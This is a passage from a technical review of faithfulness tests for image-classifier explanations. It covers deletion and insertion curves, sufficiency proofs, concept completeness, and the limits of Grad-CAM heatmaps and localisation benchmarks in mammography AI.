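|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Each quarter of a curve adds 0.25 times its average height to the area under it. The insertion area is 0.25 × (0.40 + 0.75 + 0.825 + 0.875) = 0.71, and the deletion area is 0.25 × (0.60 + 0.25 + 0.175 + 0.125) = 0.29. If the score changed at a constant rate, as it might if the pixel ranking were uninformative, both areas would be 0.50.

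These areas are hard to compare between papers. A model whose scores run from 0.4 to 0.6 produces flatter curves than one whose scores run from 0.1 to 0.9, even if their heatmaps are equally good. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* normalises the areas for this reason. Researchers also use different procedures under the same name. Trędowicz and colleagues delete the least important pixels first, so a larger area is better in their deletion test. *FRInGe* (2026), a paper on a variant of integrated gradients, ranks pixels by the size of their attribution regardless of sign, which puts strong evidence against a class near the top. Trędowicz and colleagues keep the signs for some methods and find that the score can rise above its original value as the most negative pixels are deleted.

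### Masked images are unlike anything the model was trained on

A mammography model is trained on whole mammograms, so its score may drop on a patch of tissue against a grey background simply because the masked image differs from its training images. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection to such tests. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) credit Hooker and colleagues with the same objection.

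Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs with the deletion test and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the fill. Insertion rankings were much more stable across 11 fills, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside what the network had learned from. The researchers suggest that the method that scores highest on insertion is the one that gets the network back to a recognisable image soonest.

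A good fill should remove the information in the covered region without making the image strange. None of the tested fills did both, including one that used a separate model to generate plausible content. With most fills, the network confidently predicted a class even when the image contained only the fill.

The choice of fill would matter even if strange images caused no trouble. Picard and colleagues prove this for a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If pixel A has weight 2 and value 0.1, and pixel B has weight 1 and value 0.9, setting them to black changes the output by 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B. Adding random noise with an average of 0.5 changes it by an average of 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B. B is therefore more important when the fill is black, and A is more important when it is noise. Both rankings are correct, because removing a pixel means something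 different under each fill.

In a mammogram, black fill can look like fat and grey fill like dense tissue. A blurred fill would wipe out fine calcifications but leave a bright smudge where a mass had been. Such leftovers can contribute to the prediction. When Trędowicz and colleagues switched from grey to blurred fill with the same masks, the average probability of the original class over ten photographs rose from 0.68 to 0.93, and for a photograph of a spaniel it rose from 0.34 to 0.93. They point out that the method had optimised its masks with blurred surroundings, so the grey test is harsh. Even so, the evidence sufficient for the spaniel included a blurry view of everything else as well as the highlighted pixels.

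Retraining is the most direct reply to the objection. In ROAR ("remove and retrain"), researchers delete the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, train a new model on the altered images and measure its accuracy. The new model has seen many such images, so their strangeness no longer explains a drop in accuracy. But the result describes the new model rather than the original. If the original relied on the mass in one view, the new one may learn to use the other view and lose no accuracy, and a heatmap that was right about the original would fail the test. ROAR also requires a full training run for every method and cut-off, and it produces a figure for a whole dataset, so it cannot assess a particular patient's heatmap.

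Using a more realistic fill takes less computation. ROAD, which Trędowicz and colleagues used for the comparison at 10% and 20%, estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. They also tested it with a random map, which explains nothing. On one network, keeping a random 10% of pixels preserved 52% of the class probability, compared with 59% for SEAMS and 28% for integrated gradients. The random map did well because its pixels were spread evenly over the photograph, so ROAD could rebuild most of the picture from them, which it could not do from a heatmap with one compact patch over a mass.

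Picard and colleagues instead generate a fill image that produces no activation in the network's last hidden layer. They report a better compromise between removing information and keeping the image familiar, but not a full solution. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) changes the model as well as the fill, so that the model predicts from an image whose unselected parts contain noise fitted to that image. The masks are faithful to this masked prediction by construction, and the paper uses insertion and deletion curves to test whether they also explain the unmasked prediction.

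Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to survey 617 explainability papers from 2023 and 2024, and 56% of them claimed to evaluate faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third common measure can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Choosing a test is therefore part of deciding what the explanation should show. Shanklin and colleagues ask evaluators to state which altered inputs they compare, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results, and to justify each choice by the setting in which people will use the explanation.

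### When either view would be enough

Suppose a model scores the two views of a breast separately and reports the higher score:

F = max(a, b)

Here a and b are the scores for the craniocaudal (top-down) and oblique views, respectively. Both views show the mass clearly, so a = b = 0.90, and a view without the mass scores 0.

| Mass visible in | Model's score |
|---|---|
| Both views | 0.90 |
| Craniocaudal view only | 0.90 |
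| Oblique view only | 0.90 |
| Neither view | 0 |

A heatmap that marks only the craniocaudal view has a perfect sufficiency loss of 0, because the model makes the same prediction from that view alone. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst result here, because the model still detects the mass in the oblique view after the engineer deletes the mass from the craniocaudal one.

A method that looks for the smallest sufficient explanation will drop one of the two mammographic views, and which one it drops may depend on arbitrary details of the search. The radiologist needs both to place the mass on the clock face, because the craniocaudal view shows whether it is toward the inner or outer side of the breast and the oblique view shows roughly how high it is.

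Trędowicz and colleagues observed the same behaviour in photographs with several objects of one kind. Their masks covered only a few of the objects, while a sensitivity-based method highlighted all of them. They attribute this to the sufficiency objective, not to a failure to locate the objects. That seems right, but it means a small explanation can be incomplete because it meets its objective.

In this model, the sufficiency test can also rank the less useful of two explanations higher. Suppose the centre of the mass scores 0.70 on its own and the rim 0.40. An explanation that marks the whole mass in one view has a sufficiency loss of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0. One that marks only the centre in both views has a loss of 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 and a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. The first explanation does better on the sufficiency test, although a radiologist trying to locate the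 mass would prefer the second.

One remedy is to require an explanation to be both sufficient and necessary. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) computes pixel sets that meet both conditions and calls them complete. In the example, such a set would have to include the mass in both views, but it would not show how the model combines the two scores. A model that reports the lower score, F = min(a, b), would give the same set, even though its score would fall sharply if the radiologist dismissed the finding in one view. Listing every minimal sufficient set would distinguish the two models, because the maximum has two such sets, one for each view, while the minimum has a single set that includes the mass in both.

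### Proving that a set of pixels is sufficient

A test with grey fill covers only grey fill. Some researchers use software that checks neural networks mathematically to cover every fill within a stated range. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) call a set of pixels S sufficient if the predicted class stays the same for every image that matches the original on S and differs elsewhere by at most a distance ε.

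They illustrate the idea with a tiny network that takes three numbers. For the input (0, 1, 1), it predicts class 2. They fix the last two numbers and let the first take any value from 0 to 1. Following the lowest and highest possible values through the network shows that the output for class 1 stays between 15 and 22 and the output for class 2 between 46 and 55. The output for class 2 is always higher, so the last two numbers are sufficient for the prediction.

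The usual procedure for finding a smaller set starts with the whole image, which is trivially sufficient, and tries to free the pixels one at a time. If the verifier can still prove the prediction, the pixel stays free. Otherwise, it goes back into the explanation. The final set is minimal, because freeing any further pixel would break the guarantee, but it may not be the smallest possible. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) give an example in which two features form a minimal set although a third feature is sufficient alone. Finding the smallest set is harder. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes the exact problem as intractable for general neural networks, with an exception for models that add up separate functions of individual features.

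These proofs expose weaknesses in methods that only sample possible fills. Bassan and colleagues checked two such methods, Anchors and SIS, on 100 images from each of three datasets. On handwritten digits, only 25% of the sets from Anchors and 22% from SIS were provably sufficient. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs, the figures were 3% and 0%.

Finding provably sufficient sets of pixels can take a lot of computing time. The improved procedure of Bassan and colleagues took an average of about 2 minutes for a handwritten digit (784 pixels), 20 minutes for a CIFAR-10 photograph (1,024 pixels) and nearly 3 hours for a traffic sign. The method of Boumazouza and colleagues is much faster on some networks. For one traffic-sign model, it found sufficient sets averaging 322 pixels in about 7 seconds, compared with 338 pixels in 185 seconds for an earlier method. They also report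 the first such explanations for a small residual network on CIFAR-10.

The demonstrations therefore use images of up to about a thousand pixels, while a full-resolution mammogram has roughly ten million. Bassan and colleagues' method took a little over a second per pixel on CIFAR-10. At that speed, one mammogram would take more than four months, and a larger network would make each step slower. Shrinking the mammogram to a thousand pixels would remove the fine calcifications and the detail of a mass's margin.

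The guarantee is also narrower than the word "sufficient" suggests. Boumazouza and colleagues let each pixel vary by 0.05 for the digits and 0.01 for the traffic signs. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, these changes are faint, much smaller than covering the rest of the breast. When no permitted change can alter the prediction, the empty set is sufficient, so the explanation contains no pixels. They left such images out of their averages. For a mammogram with an obvious cancer, the explanation could be empty simply because the permitted changes are too small to alter the model's prediction.

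*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) argues that pixels are the wrong units of explanation for human users. It studies networks that explain a prediction by showing similar training examples, and reports that these examples are usually not enough to determine the prediction.

### A completeness score for concepts

A radiologist would rather read "spiculated margin" than a list of pixels. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure whether a set of such concepts is sufficient. They represent each concept as a direction in the activations of one of the network's layers and calculate how strongly each part of the image points in that direction. A small additional network then tries to rebuild the activations from these concept scores alone, and the remaining layers of the original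 model make a prediction from the result. The completeness score compares the accuracy of that prediction with the accuracy of the original model:

completeness = (best accuracy from concepts − chance) / (model's accuracy − chance)

If the full model has an accuracy of 0.87, the concepts alone give 0.80 and guessing gives 0.50, then the score is (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.87 − 0.50) = 0.81. The concepts preserve about four fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. In an experiment on film reviews, Yeh and colleagues found four concepts that together scored 0.97 for a model with an accuracy of 0.9. Two of the concepts contained mostly negative phrases and the other two mostly positive ones.

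An XOR example shows why individually relevant concepts may not be enough. Each concept is present or absent with equal probability, independently of the others, and the model outputs 1 if an odd number of them are present. Someone who knows whether each concept but one is present still cannot do better than guessing, because the missing concept reverses the answer half the time. The completeness score of this incomplete set is therefore (0.50 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0. Adding the last concept raises it to 1.

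Yeh and colleagues also divide the total score among the concepts using Shapley values. In the XOR example with three concepts, each gets one third of the score, although any two of them together score zero. The Shapley values divide the full set's score fairly, but they don't measure how much of the model's behaviour each concept explains alone.

The score is an average over a dataset, so it does not guarantee anything about an individual patient. In a set of 1,000 mammograms, accuracies of 0.87 and 0.80 mean that the model classifies about 870 correctly and predictions from the concepts alone are correct for about 800. The model is therefore right and the concept-based prediction wrong for at least 70 patients. If the two make their mistakes on different patients, they disagree on as many as 330. The score is 0.81 whether they disagree on 70 patients or 330, and it does not show which patients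 these are, so they might all have dense breasts.

A high score also does not show that the concepts mean anything to people. Yeh and colleagues add a separate term to their method to encourage coherent concepts, and suggest that a high score with incoherent concepts may mean the network relies on something people would struggle to understand.

### What reconstruction guarantees

In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) ask how well concepts recover the model's actual outputs, whereas Yeh and colleagues count correct diagnoses. Kůr and colleagues divide the model into an early part that turns an image into activations and a head that turns those activations into an output. An encoder converts the activations into concept values, and a decoder approximates the activations from those values.

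They define three errors. Reconstruction error is the difference between the original and rebuilt activations. Fidelity error is the difference between the model's original output and its output from the rebuilt activations. Model completeness error is the smallest output error that any head could achieve from the concept values. Their main result is:

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

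L is the largest factor by which the head can magnify a difference in its input, and the theorem assumes that L is finite. The right-hand inequality holds because the head receives reconstructed activations and can magnify the reconstruction error by at most L. The left-hand one holds because the decoder followed by the original head is one way to get from concepts to an output, and the best way cannot be worse. If L is 2 and the reconstruction error is 0.1, both output errors are at most 0.2. If the reconstruction is perfect, both are zero for any L.

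Kůr and colleagues also connect this kind of sufficiency with additive completeness. If the decoder and head together only take a weighted sum of the concept values and add a constant, three common attribution rules give the same contributions. These add up exactly to the output from the rebuilt activations, so their sum differs from the original output only by the fidelity error. This typically holds for a logit but not for the probability a clinic would see. For nonlinear models, a further theorem bounds the discrepancy if the gradient does not change too quickly.

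The bounds were loose in tests on ResNet-50. The actual fidelity error was between about a tenth and a quarter of the bound, depending on the layer. With a nonlinear decoder, the bound on the attribution error was 100 to 1,000 times the actual error, which is too loose to be reassuring.

All these errors are root-mean-square averages over a distribution of inputs, so the average can be small even when the error for one patient is large. An error of 0.2 on the logits of 1,000 patients could mean 999 perfect reconstructions and one that is off by √(1,000 × 0.2²) ≈ 6.3. For that patient, the logit might be 3 in the model and −3.3 in the explanation, which corresponds to cancer probabilities of 0.95 and 0.04.

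Kůr and colleagues state that their guarantees do not establish what the concepts mean. An encoder that copied every activation would satisfy the theorem with zero error but would be no more readable than the full list of weights.

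## What a heatmap shows of a mammogram and what it leaves out

Grad-CAM discards most of a network's activations to produce a picture that a radiologist can read at a glance. For a mammogram of 512 × 512 pixels, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 produces 2,048 grids of 16 × 16 cells, or about 524,000 numbers. Grad-CAM combines them into one grid of 256 numbers and shows that grid as colours.

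### From activations to colours

Each of the 2,048 grids is called a channel. A channel responds to some pattern that the network has learned, and the number in each cell is the strength of the response in that part of the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combine the channels with two formulas:

α_k = (1/Z) × Σ_ij ∂y/∂A^k_ij

L_ij = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k_ij)

Here y is the model's raw cancer score before conversion to a probability, A^k_ij is the activation of channel k in cell (i, j), and Z is the number of cells. The first formula averages the gradient of the score over all cells to give each channel one weight. The second adds up the weighted activations in each cell and replaces negative totals with zero. The software then enlarges the grid to the size of the mammogram by interpolating between neighbouring cells, rescales the values to between 0 and 1, and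 gives each value a colour.

Suppose a very small network has two channels, with weights of 2 and −1, and three cells:

| Cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Weighted total | Negatives removed | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiculated mass | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Coarse calcifications | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Other tissue | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

Many networks average each channel over the whole image and pass the averages to one final layer. A derivation by Selvaraju and colleagues implies that in such a network the weighted totals add up to the raw score, apart from any constant in the final layer. The score here is 5 − 4 + 1 = 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. At this stage the map has additive completeness relative to a baseline at which every activation is zero. Once the software removes the −4, the map loses this property because the remaining values add up to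 6 instead of 2.

The −4 was the evidence against cancer. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative totals because these probably belong to other categories in the image, and they report that maps locate the chosen object less well when negative totals are kept. Removing them makes sense for finding a cat in a photograph, but in a mammogram the other category is a benign finding, and a radiologist deciding on a biopsy wants to weigh the evidence for it.

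Rescaling removes the absolute strength of the evidence. If every activation in the table were a tenth as large, the score would be 0.2 and the probability 0.55, but the heatmap would be identical. It would also be identical if channel 2 responded to the coarse calcifications with a strength of 10 instead of 4, which would lower the score to −4 and the probability to 0.02. A radiologist who sees the probability next to the heatmap can tell the three mammograms apart, but she can't see why the last one scored so low.

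Grad-CAM loses some information even earlier, when it adds the channels together. The mass's total of 5 is the sum of +6 from channel 1 and −1 from channel 2, so evidence for and against cancer can cancel within a cell. The total also doesn't show which patterns the network responded to.

Grad-CAM explains one output at a time. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a photograph of a cat and a dog and obtained one map that marks only the cat and another that marks only the dog. A mammography model with a single cancer score has one map. A model with separate malignant and benign scores has two, and showing only the malignant map omits whatever raised the benign score.

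Draelos and Carin (2020) point out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that averaging the gradients can also put the highlight in the wrong place. Suppose a channel has two cells, with activations of 1 and 4 and gradients of 3 and −0.5. The first cell contributes 1 × 3 = 3 to the score and the second contributes 4 × (−0.5) = −2. The average gradient is 1.25, so Grad-CAM gives the cells values of 1.25 and 5, and the heatmap is brightest over the cell that lowered the score.

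Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and gives 3 and −2. They prove that if a network ends in one fully connected layer, HiResCAM applied to the last convolutional layer highlights the locations that raise the score. For one photograph, Grad-CAM made it look as if the model had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM showed that other parts of the picture had contributed.

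The two methods give the same heatmap for networks that average each channel before the final layer, because the gradient is then the same in every cell. The standard ResNet-50 has this design, so the error does not affect every Grad-CAM heatmap in the mammography literature.

### The size of one cell

A ResNet halves the width and height of its grid five times, so each cell of the last layer corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 input pixels. If a mammogram's pixels are 70 micrometres wide, each cell is 2.24 mm wide. Researchers often shrink mammograms before giving them to a network. If they reduce the width and height fourfold, each cell is 128 original pixels wide, or about 9 mm.

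A suspicious calcification is less than half a millimetre across, so it fills at most 5% of the area of a 2.24 mm cell and 0.3% of a 9 mm cell. When several lie within one cell, the heatmap looks the same whether they form a line or are loosely scattered. A mass 10 mm across spans four or five of the smaller cells but about one of the larger ones. Neither grid can show whether enough of the border is sharp for a radiologist to call the mass circumscribed.

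Enlarging the heatmap's grid makes its coarseness hard to notice. Interpolation turns a few square cells into a smooth patch with a rounded edge, which may look like the outline of a lesion but comes from blending neighbouring numbers. The patch is also an imprecise guide to what the network used, because each cell's activation depends on a much larger area of the image than the square it represents.

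A model can use fine detail that its heatmap is too coarse to show. A channel may respond strongly to thin, branching calcifications even though the map shows only a 2 mm square. Shrinking the mammogram, however, removes detail from the model's input. After a fourfold reduction, a half-millimetre calcification is less than two pixels wide, so its shape is lost before the image reaches the model, and no explanation method can recover it.

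Grad-CAM can use an earlier layer with smaller cells, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from earlier layers were much worse at separating classes. They also offer Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse map by a pixel-level map from guided backpropagation. For a tiger cat, the result shows the animal's stripes as well as its position.

A sharp picture of a spiculated border would appeal to a radiologist, but it might have little to do with the model. Draelos and Carin cite experiments by Adebayo and colleagues in which guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM still produced convincing pictures after the researchers randomised the model's parameters. Ordinary Grad-CAM passed the same test. The detail that the guided methods add is therefore plausible but not reliably faithful to the model.

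Some mammography models compute finer maps as part of their prediction. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) tested one called GLAM, which uses grids of three sizes. On an image of 2,944 × 1,920 pixels, the coarsest grid has 46 × 30 cells and the finest has 184 × 120. If the pixels were 70 micrometres wide, the coarsest cells would be about 4.5 mm wide and the finest about 1.1 mm, which is more than twice the width of a suspicious calcification.

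### How often the brightest point falls on the cancer

Researchers can compare the location of a highlight with the lesions that radiologists have marked. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced a simple check for photographs, the Pointing Game, which counts a hit if the brightest point of a map lies on the target object. The score is the fraction of maps with a hit.

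Cerekci, Alis and colleagues (2024) tested whether the brightest point of a saliency map fell on the cancer in a mammogram. Their paper, *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods*, is the benchmark that Pesapane and colleagues describe. They collected examinations of 2,992 women from three hospitals, half of whom had cancer, and kept 748 women for testing. Three radiologists together drew boxes around the cancers in both views, guided by the pathology reports. The model was a ResNet-50 that received images of 512 × 512 pixels. They counted a hit when the map's brightest point was inside a box or within 15 pixels of one.

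In the women with cancer, Grad-CAM scored 0.41, Grad-CAM++ (designed to capture several regions at once) scored 0.30, and Eigen-CAM (which extracts the dominant pattern in the activations) scored 0.35. The differences were not statistically significant, so the study does not show that Grad-CAM is the best of the three.

These scores are low but far above chance. A box 50 pixels wide with its 15-pixel margin covers about 2% of the image, so a random point would rarely land in it. But the brightest point was still away from the cancer in more than half the cases.

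The model missed 31% of the cancers. When Cerekci and colleagues counted only the cancers it had detected, the heatmap scores were 0.41, 0.31 and 0.36, almost the same as before. The heatmaps for missed cancers must therefore have landed on the lesion nearly as often as those for detected ones. This can happen because rescaling gives a heatmap a bright spot however low the model's cancer score is. A well-placed highlight is thus poor evidence that the model has recognised a cancer.

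The network's design may have reduced the scores. Cerekci and colleagues fed it the two views of a breast as two channels of one image, like the red, green and blue channels of a colour photograph. Grad-CAM produces one grid for such an input. A lesion is usually at a different height in each view, so if they laid the same grid over both, its brightest point could often fall inside only one of the two boxes. A network that processed each view separately would not have this problem.

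### How much of the lesion the heatmap covers

A year later, an overlapping group of researchers reported what look like much better results. Camurdan, Tanyel and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-efficient, patch-based, explainable deep learning using curriculum method for breast cancer detection*, measured the overlap ratio of Grad-CAM heatmaps:

overlap ratio = (highlighted pixels inside the radiologists' boxes) / (all pixels inside the boxes)

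Four versions of a model were trained on mammograms from 1,482 women and tested on mammograms from 494. The baseline learned only from labels for whether each image contained cancer. The other three first trained on small patches, using the radiologists' boxes for 20%, 40% or 100% of the data. Over ten training runs, the overlap ratio averaged 60.3% for the baseline and 64.2% for the version trained with all the boxes. On 4,276 examinations from another hospital, the averages were 57.2% and 62.9%.

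Camurdan and colleagues describe the increase as better explainability. They used Grad-CAM throughout, so the improvement was in the model, which had learned from boxes marking where cancers were. This is a benefit if the model now relies more on lesions. In two women, the baseline missed the cancers and its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant areas, including the nipple. The version trained with 20% of the boxes found the cancers and highlighted them.

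The overlap ratio does not directly penalise highlighting too much, so a heatmap that coloured the whole breast would score 100%. Camurdan and colleagues counted the "top pixels" of each map as highlighted but do not state the cut-off, which makes a ratio of 60% hard to interpret. Dividing the overlap by the highlighted area instead of the lesion area gives activation precision, the proportion of the highlight that lies on the lesion.

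Mellado, Mayeta-Revilla and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying clinically relevant findings in breast cancer using deep learning*, also used the Pointing Game, with their own method, CorRELAX. It slides a 256 × 256 pixel window across the mammogram in 48-pixel steps and runs a classifier on each window. The predictions form one map for each type of finding. To make a second map, the method covers random parts of each window 2,560 times and measures how closely the network's internal features and its predictions change together.

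The reported average scores are 0.64 for the prediction map and 0.56 for the correlation map, but these do not follow from the separate results for each type of finding. Weighting those results by the number of cases gives 227 hits out of 456 (0.50) for the prediction map and 200 out of 456 (0.44) for the correlation map.

The results for each type of finding are more informative. The prediction map scored 0.77 for suspicious calcifications, 0.52 for masses, 0.27 for asymmetries and zero for the 24 cases of architectural distortion. High resolution may have helped with the calcifications, although a box around a scattered group can be large and therefore easy to hit. The low score for asymmetries is unsurprising because the method examines each view separately and doesn't compare the two breasts.

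The prediction map is also closer to a lesion detector's output than to an explanation. It shows what the classifier predicted for each window, and there is no single prediction for the whole mammogram for it to explain. Mellado and colleagues compare their 0.52 for masses with Grad-CAM's 0.41, and they describe the 0.41 as a result for masses only. The earlier benchmark also included cancers that appeared as calcifications, so the comparison does not hold.

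### The best detector had the worst overlap

Pertuz, Ortega and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence*, used a stricter measure to compare four published detection systems. They took mammograms from 191 Finnish women with cancer found at screening and 191 matched women without it. Two radiologists traced the contours of the lesions, which gave 370 outlines. For each one, the researchers computed a Grad-CAM heatmap and the Dice coefficient:

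Dice = 2 × (area in both the highlight and the lesion) / (area of highlight + area of lesion)

The Dice coefficient is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the areas don't overlap. Unlike the overlap ratio, it falls if the highlight is too large. If a 1 cm² lesion lies inside a 9 cm² highlight, the overlap ratio is 100% but the Dice coefficient is only 2 × 1/(9 + 1) = 0.20.

| System | Detection (AUC) | Median Dice coefficient |
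|---|---|---|
| GLAM | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| GMIC | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| DMV-CNN | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| End2End | 0.69 | 0.04 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with cancer scores higher than one without, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The heatmaps overlapped poorly with the lesions even though Pertuz and colleagues chose the brightness threshold that gave the best match. End2End was the best detector and had the lowest overlap.

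They conclude that successful systems use information from large regions of the breast, not only from lesions. This may be true, in which case a heatmap confined to the lesion would omit much of the evidence. But the study used only Grad-CAM, and a broad highlight may partly reflect the coarseness of that method. Four systems are also too few to establish a relation between detection and overlap.

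Three of the four systems barely detected cancer in these images, although their developers had reported AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on other data. A model that fails to recognise a lesion is unlikely to base its output on it, so the low overlap for these three may be due to weak models rather than bad heatmaps.

### Why the results do not combine

| Study | What the researchers scored | What counted as agreement | Result |
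|---|---|---|---|
| Cerekci and colleagues | Women with cancer among 748 tested | Brightest point in a box or within 15 pixels | 0.30 to 0.41 |
| Camurdan and colleagues | Women with cancer among 494 tested | Proportion of the box highlighted | 60% to 64% |
| Mellado and colleagues | 456 cases of findings in a public dataset | Brightest point in a box or within 48 pixels, and bright enough | 0.64 and 0.56 as published |
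| Pertuz and colleagues | 370 outlined lesions | Dice coefficient at the best threshold | 0.04 to 0.38 |

The difference between 41% and 64% in the first two rows is not evidence of progress. The Pointing Game counts heatmaps and the overlap ratio measures areas, so averaging the two is meaningless. The two Pointing Game studies use the same formula but differ in tolerance, image size, lesion types and the kind of map they test.

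The results also depend on how well the model suits the images. Jiang and colleagues tested GMIC and GLAM on Australian mammograms before and after further training on images from the same screening programme. The proportion of lesions located rose from 72.3% to 89.7% for GMIC and from 71.2% to 86.5% for GLAM. The type of map did not change, so the improvement came from the model.

### What a localisation score cannot detect

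Suppose a mammogram shows two cancers, each with an area of 1 cm². The three heatmaps below differ in ways that matter to the patient:

| Heatmap | Pointing Game | Overlap ratio | Dice coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers one cancer exactly and misses the other | Hit | 50% | 0.67 |
| Covers half of each cancer | Hit | 50% | 0.67 |
| Covers 20 cm² including both, brightest between them | Miss | 100% | 0.18 |

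A radiologist who relied on the first heatmap could overlook a cancer. The second would lead her to both cancers, yet the two heatmaps have the same three scores. The Pointing Game checks only one point, so missing a second lesion does not lower a map's score. Selvaraju and colleagues noted in 2016 that the Pointing Game measures only precision, and they changed the procedure to measure recall as well. Mellado and colleagues count several lesions of the same type in one image as a single hit.

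Counting a heatmap as a miss because its peak falls outside the lesion can also be misleading. Cerekci and colleagues show one woman whose cancer the model detected, but whose three heatmaps all peaked where there was no lesion. Two of them also had raised values inside the box around the cancer, so a radiologist looking at the whole heatmap might still have noticed the right place.

None of the four studies in the table scored heatmaps of women without a lesion, because there was no box to compare them with. These women are the large majority in a screening programme. Jiang and colleagues show two patients who had cancer in one breast. GLAM also highlighted the healthy breast, but GMIC did not. Highlights like these could lead to unnecessary recalls, but they would not affect an overlap ratio calculated only on images with cancer.

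Comparing two heatmaps is no easier. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of up to 0.96 between the maps from GLAM and GMIC. As they define it, the measure compares how many pixels of each brightness the two maps contain. Two maps that differed only in the location of a bright patch, near the nipple in one and near the armpit in the other, would have a perfect similarity of 1.

The radiologists' boxes are uncertain as well. In the same study, two experienced radiologists marked 856 cases. They knew that each contained a proven cancer and had the pathology reports, but still disagreed about the location of the lesion in 54 cases. GMIC agreed with at least one radiologist in 47 of the 54, though matching either box is easier when the two are in different places. Cerekci and colleagues and Camurdan and colleagues had their radiologists agree on the boxes together, so neither study can show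 how much of the error comes from the boxes.

A heatmap could cover the mass even if the model relied on the hospital's name, so a perfect match with an undisputed box around the lesion would not prove that the model used the lesion. To find out, an engineer has to alter the image and run the model again, or use synthetic mammograms in which she controls the lesion's location.

Even if the model did use the lesion, highlighting its location does not show which of the lesion's features mattered. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, trained a model to classify lung tumours on CT scans as benign or malignant with 86% accuracy. Its saliency maps highlighted the tumours, which a clinician might find reassuring. But the maps were too coarse to show which part of a tumour the model had used, and without positive and negative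 values they could not show whether that part had counted for or against malignancy.

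## From the location of a mass to the reasons for a biopsy

A radiologist recommends a biopsy of a mass mainly because of its appearance. *BI-RADS prediction of mammographic masses using uncertainty information* (2025) describes the two extremes: a round or oval mass with a circumscribed margin and low density, which is probably benign, and an irregular mass with a spiculated margin and high density, which is suspicious. Either could be at the same spot in the breast, so a heatmap that marks the spot correctly does not distinguish them.

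The margin seems to carry much of the information. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) presents a model that bases its diagnosis on BI-RADS descriptors. When the researchers retrained the model with one group of descriptors removed at a time, performance fell most without the margin. The AUC dropped by 5.4% to 0.781, and the model more often confused circumscribed benign masses with indistinct or spiculated malignant ones. Margins look different on ultrasound, so the loss might be larger or smaller in mammography.

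Scores from a commercial product also vary with the margin of the mass. *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model for Breast Cancer* (2025) examined software for tomosynthesis, which takes X-ray images of the breast in slices. In examinations without cancer, the median score was below the product's threshold of 0.1 for masses with circumscribed or obscured margins. The software may respond to the margin itself or to something that often occurs with it.

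### Different answers with the same heatmap

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a saliency map "leaves out all information about how relevant information is being used". In her example, a photograph of a Siberian husky, the map of the evidence for a husky looks essentially the same as the map of the evidence for a transverse flute. Rudin also objects to publishing only the map for the correct label, because if the maps for all labels are alike, that map would look just as good even if the model were always wrong.

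One photograph is not enough to establish how often this happens, and Grad-CAM did produce different maps for the cat and the dog in the picture that Selvaraju and colleagues used. But the cat and the dog were in different parts of the picture, whereas the evidence that a mass is malignant and the evidence that it is benign are both in the mass, mostly along the same border. Faithful maps for the two diagnoses could therefore look almost identical, and better localisation would make them more alike.

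*IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar argument using a vase. If a model reports that a photograph contains a vase, highlighting the vase explains the answer well. If the model has to decide whether the vase's pattern is Roman or Asian, highlighting the pattern doesn't explain its answer, because the pattern would be relevant whichever answer it gave. Finding a mass is like detecting the vase, and deciding on a biopsy is like classifying its pattern.

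Rudin accepts that saliency maps can show which parts of an image a classifier ignores. This is more useful to an engineer who suspects that a model depends on the hospital's name than to a radiologist who already assumes that the model used the mass.

### How IAIA-BL classifies a margin

Barnett, Rudin and colleagues built IAIA-BL ("interpretable AI algorithm for breast lesions"), a model that classifies a mass's margin type before it estimates the probability of cancer. Someone has to give it a cropped image of the mass because it does not search for masses itself.

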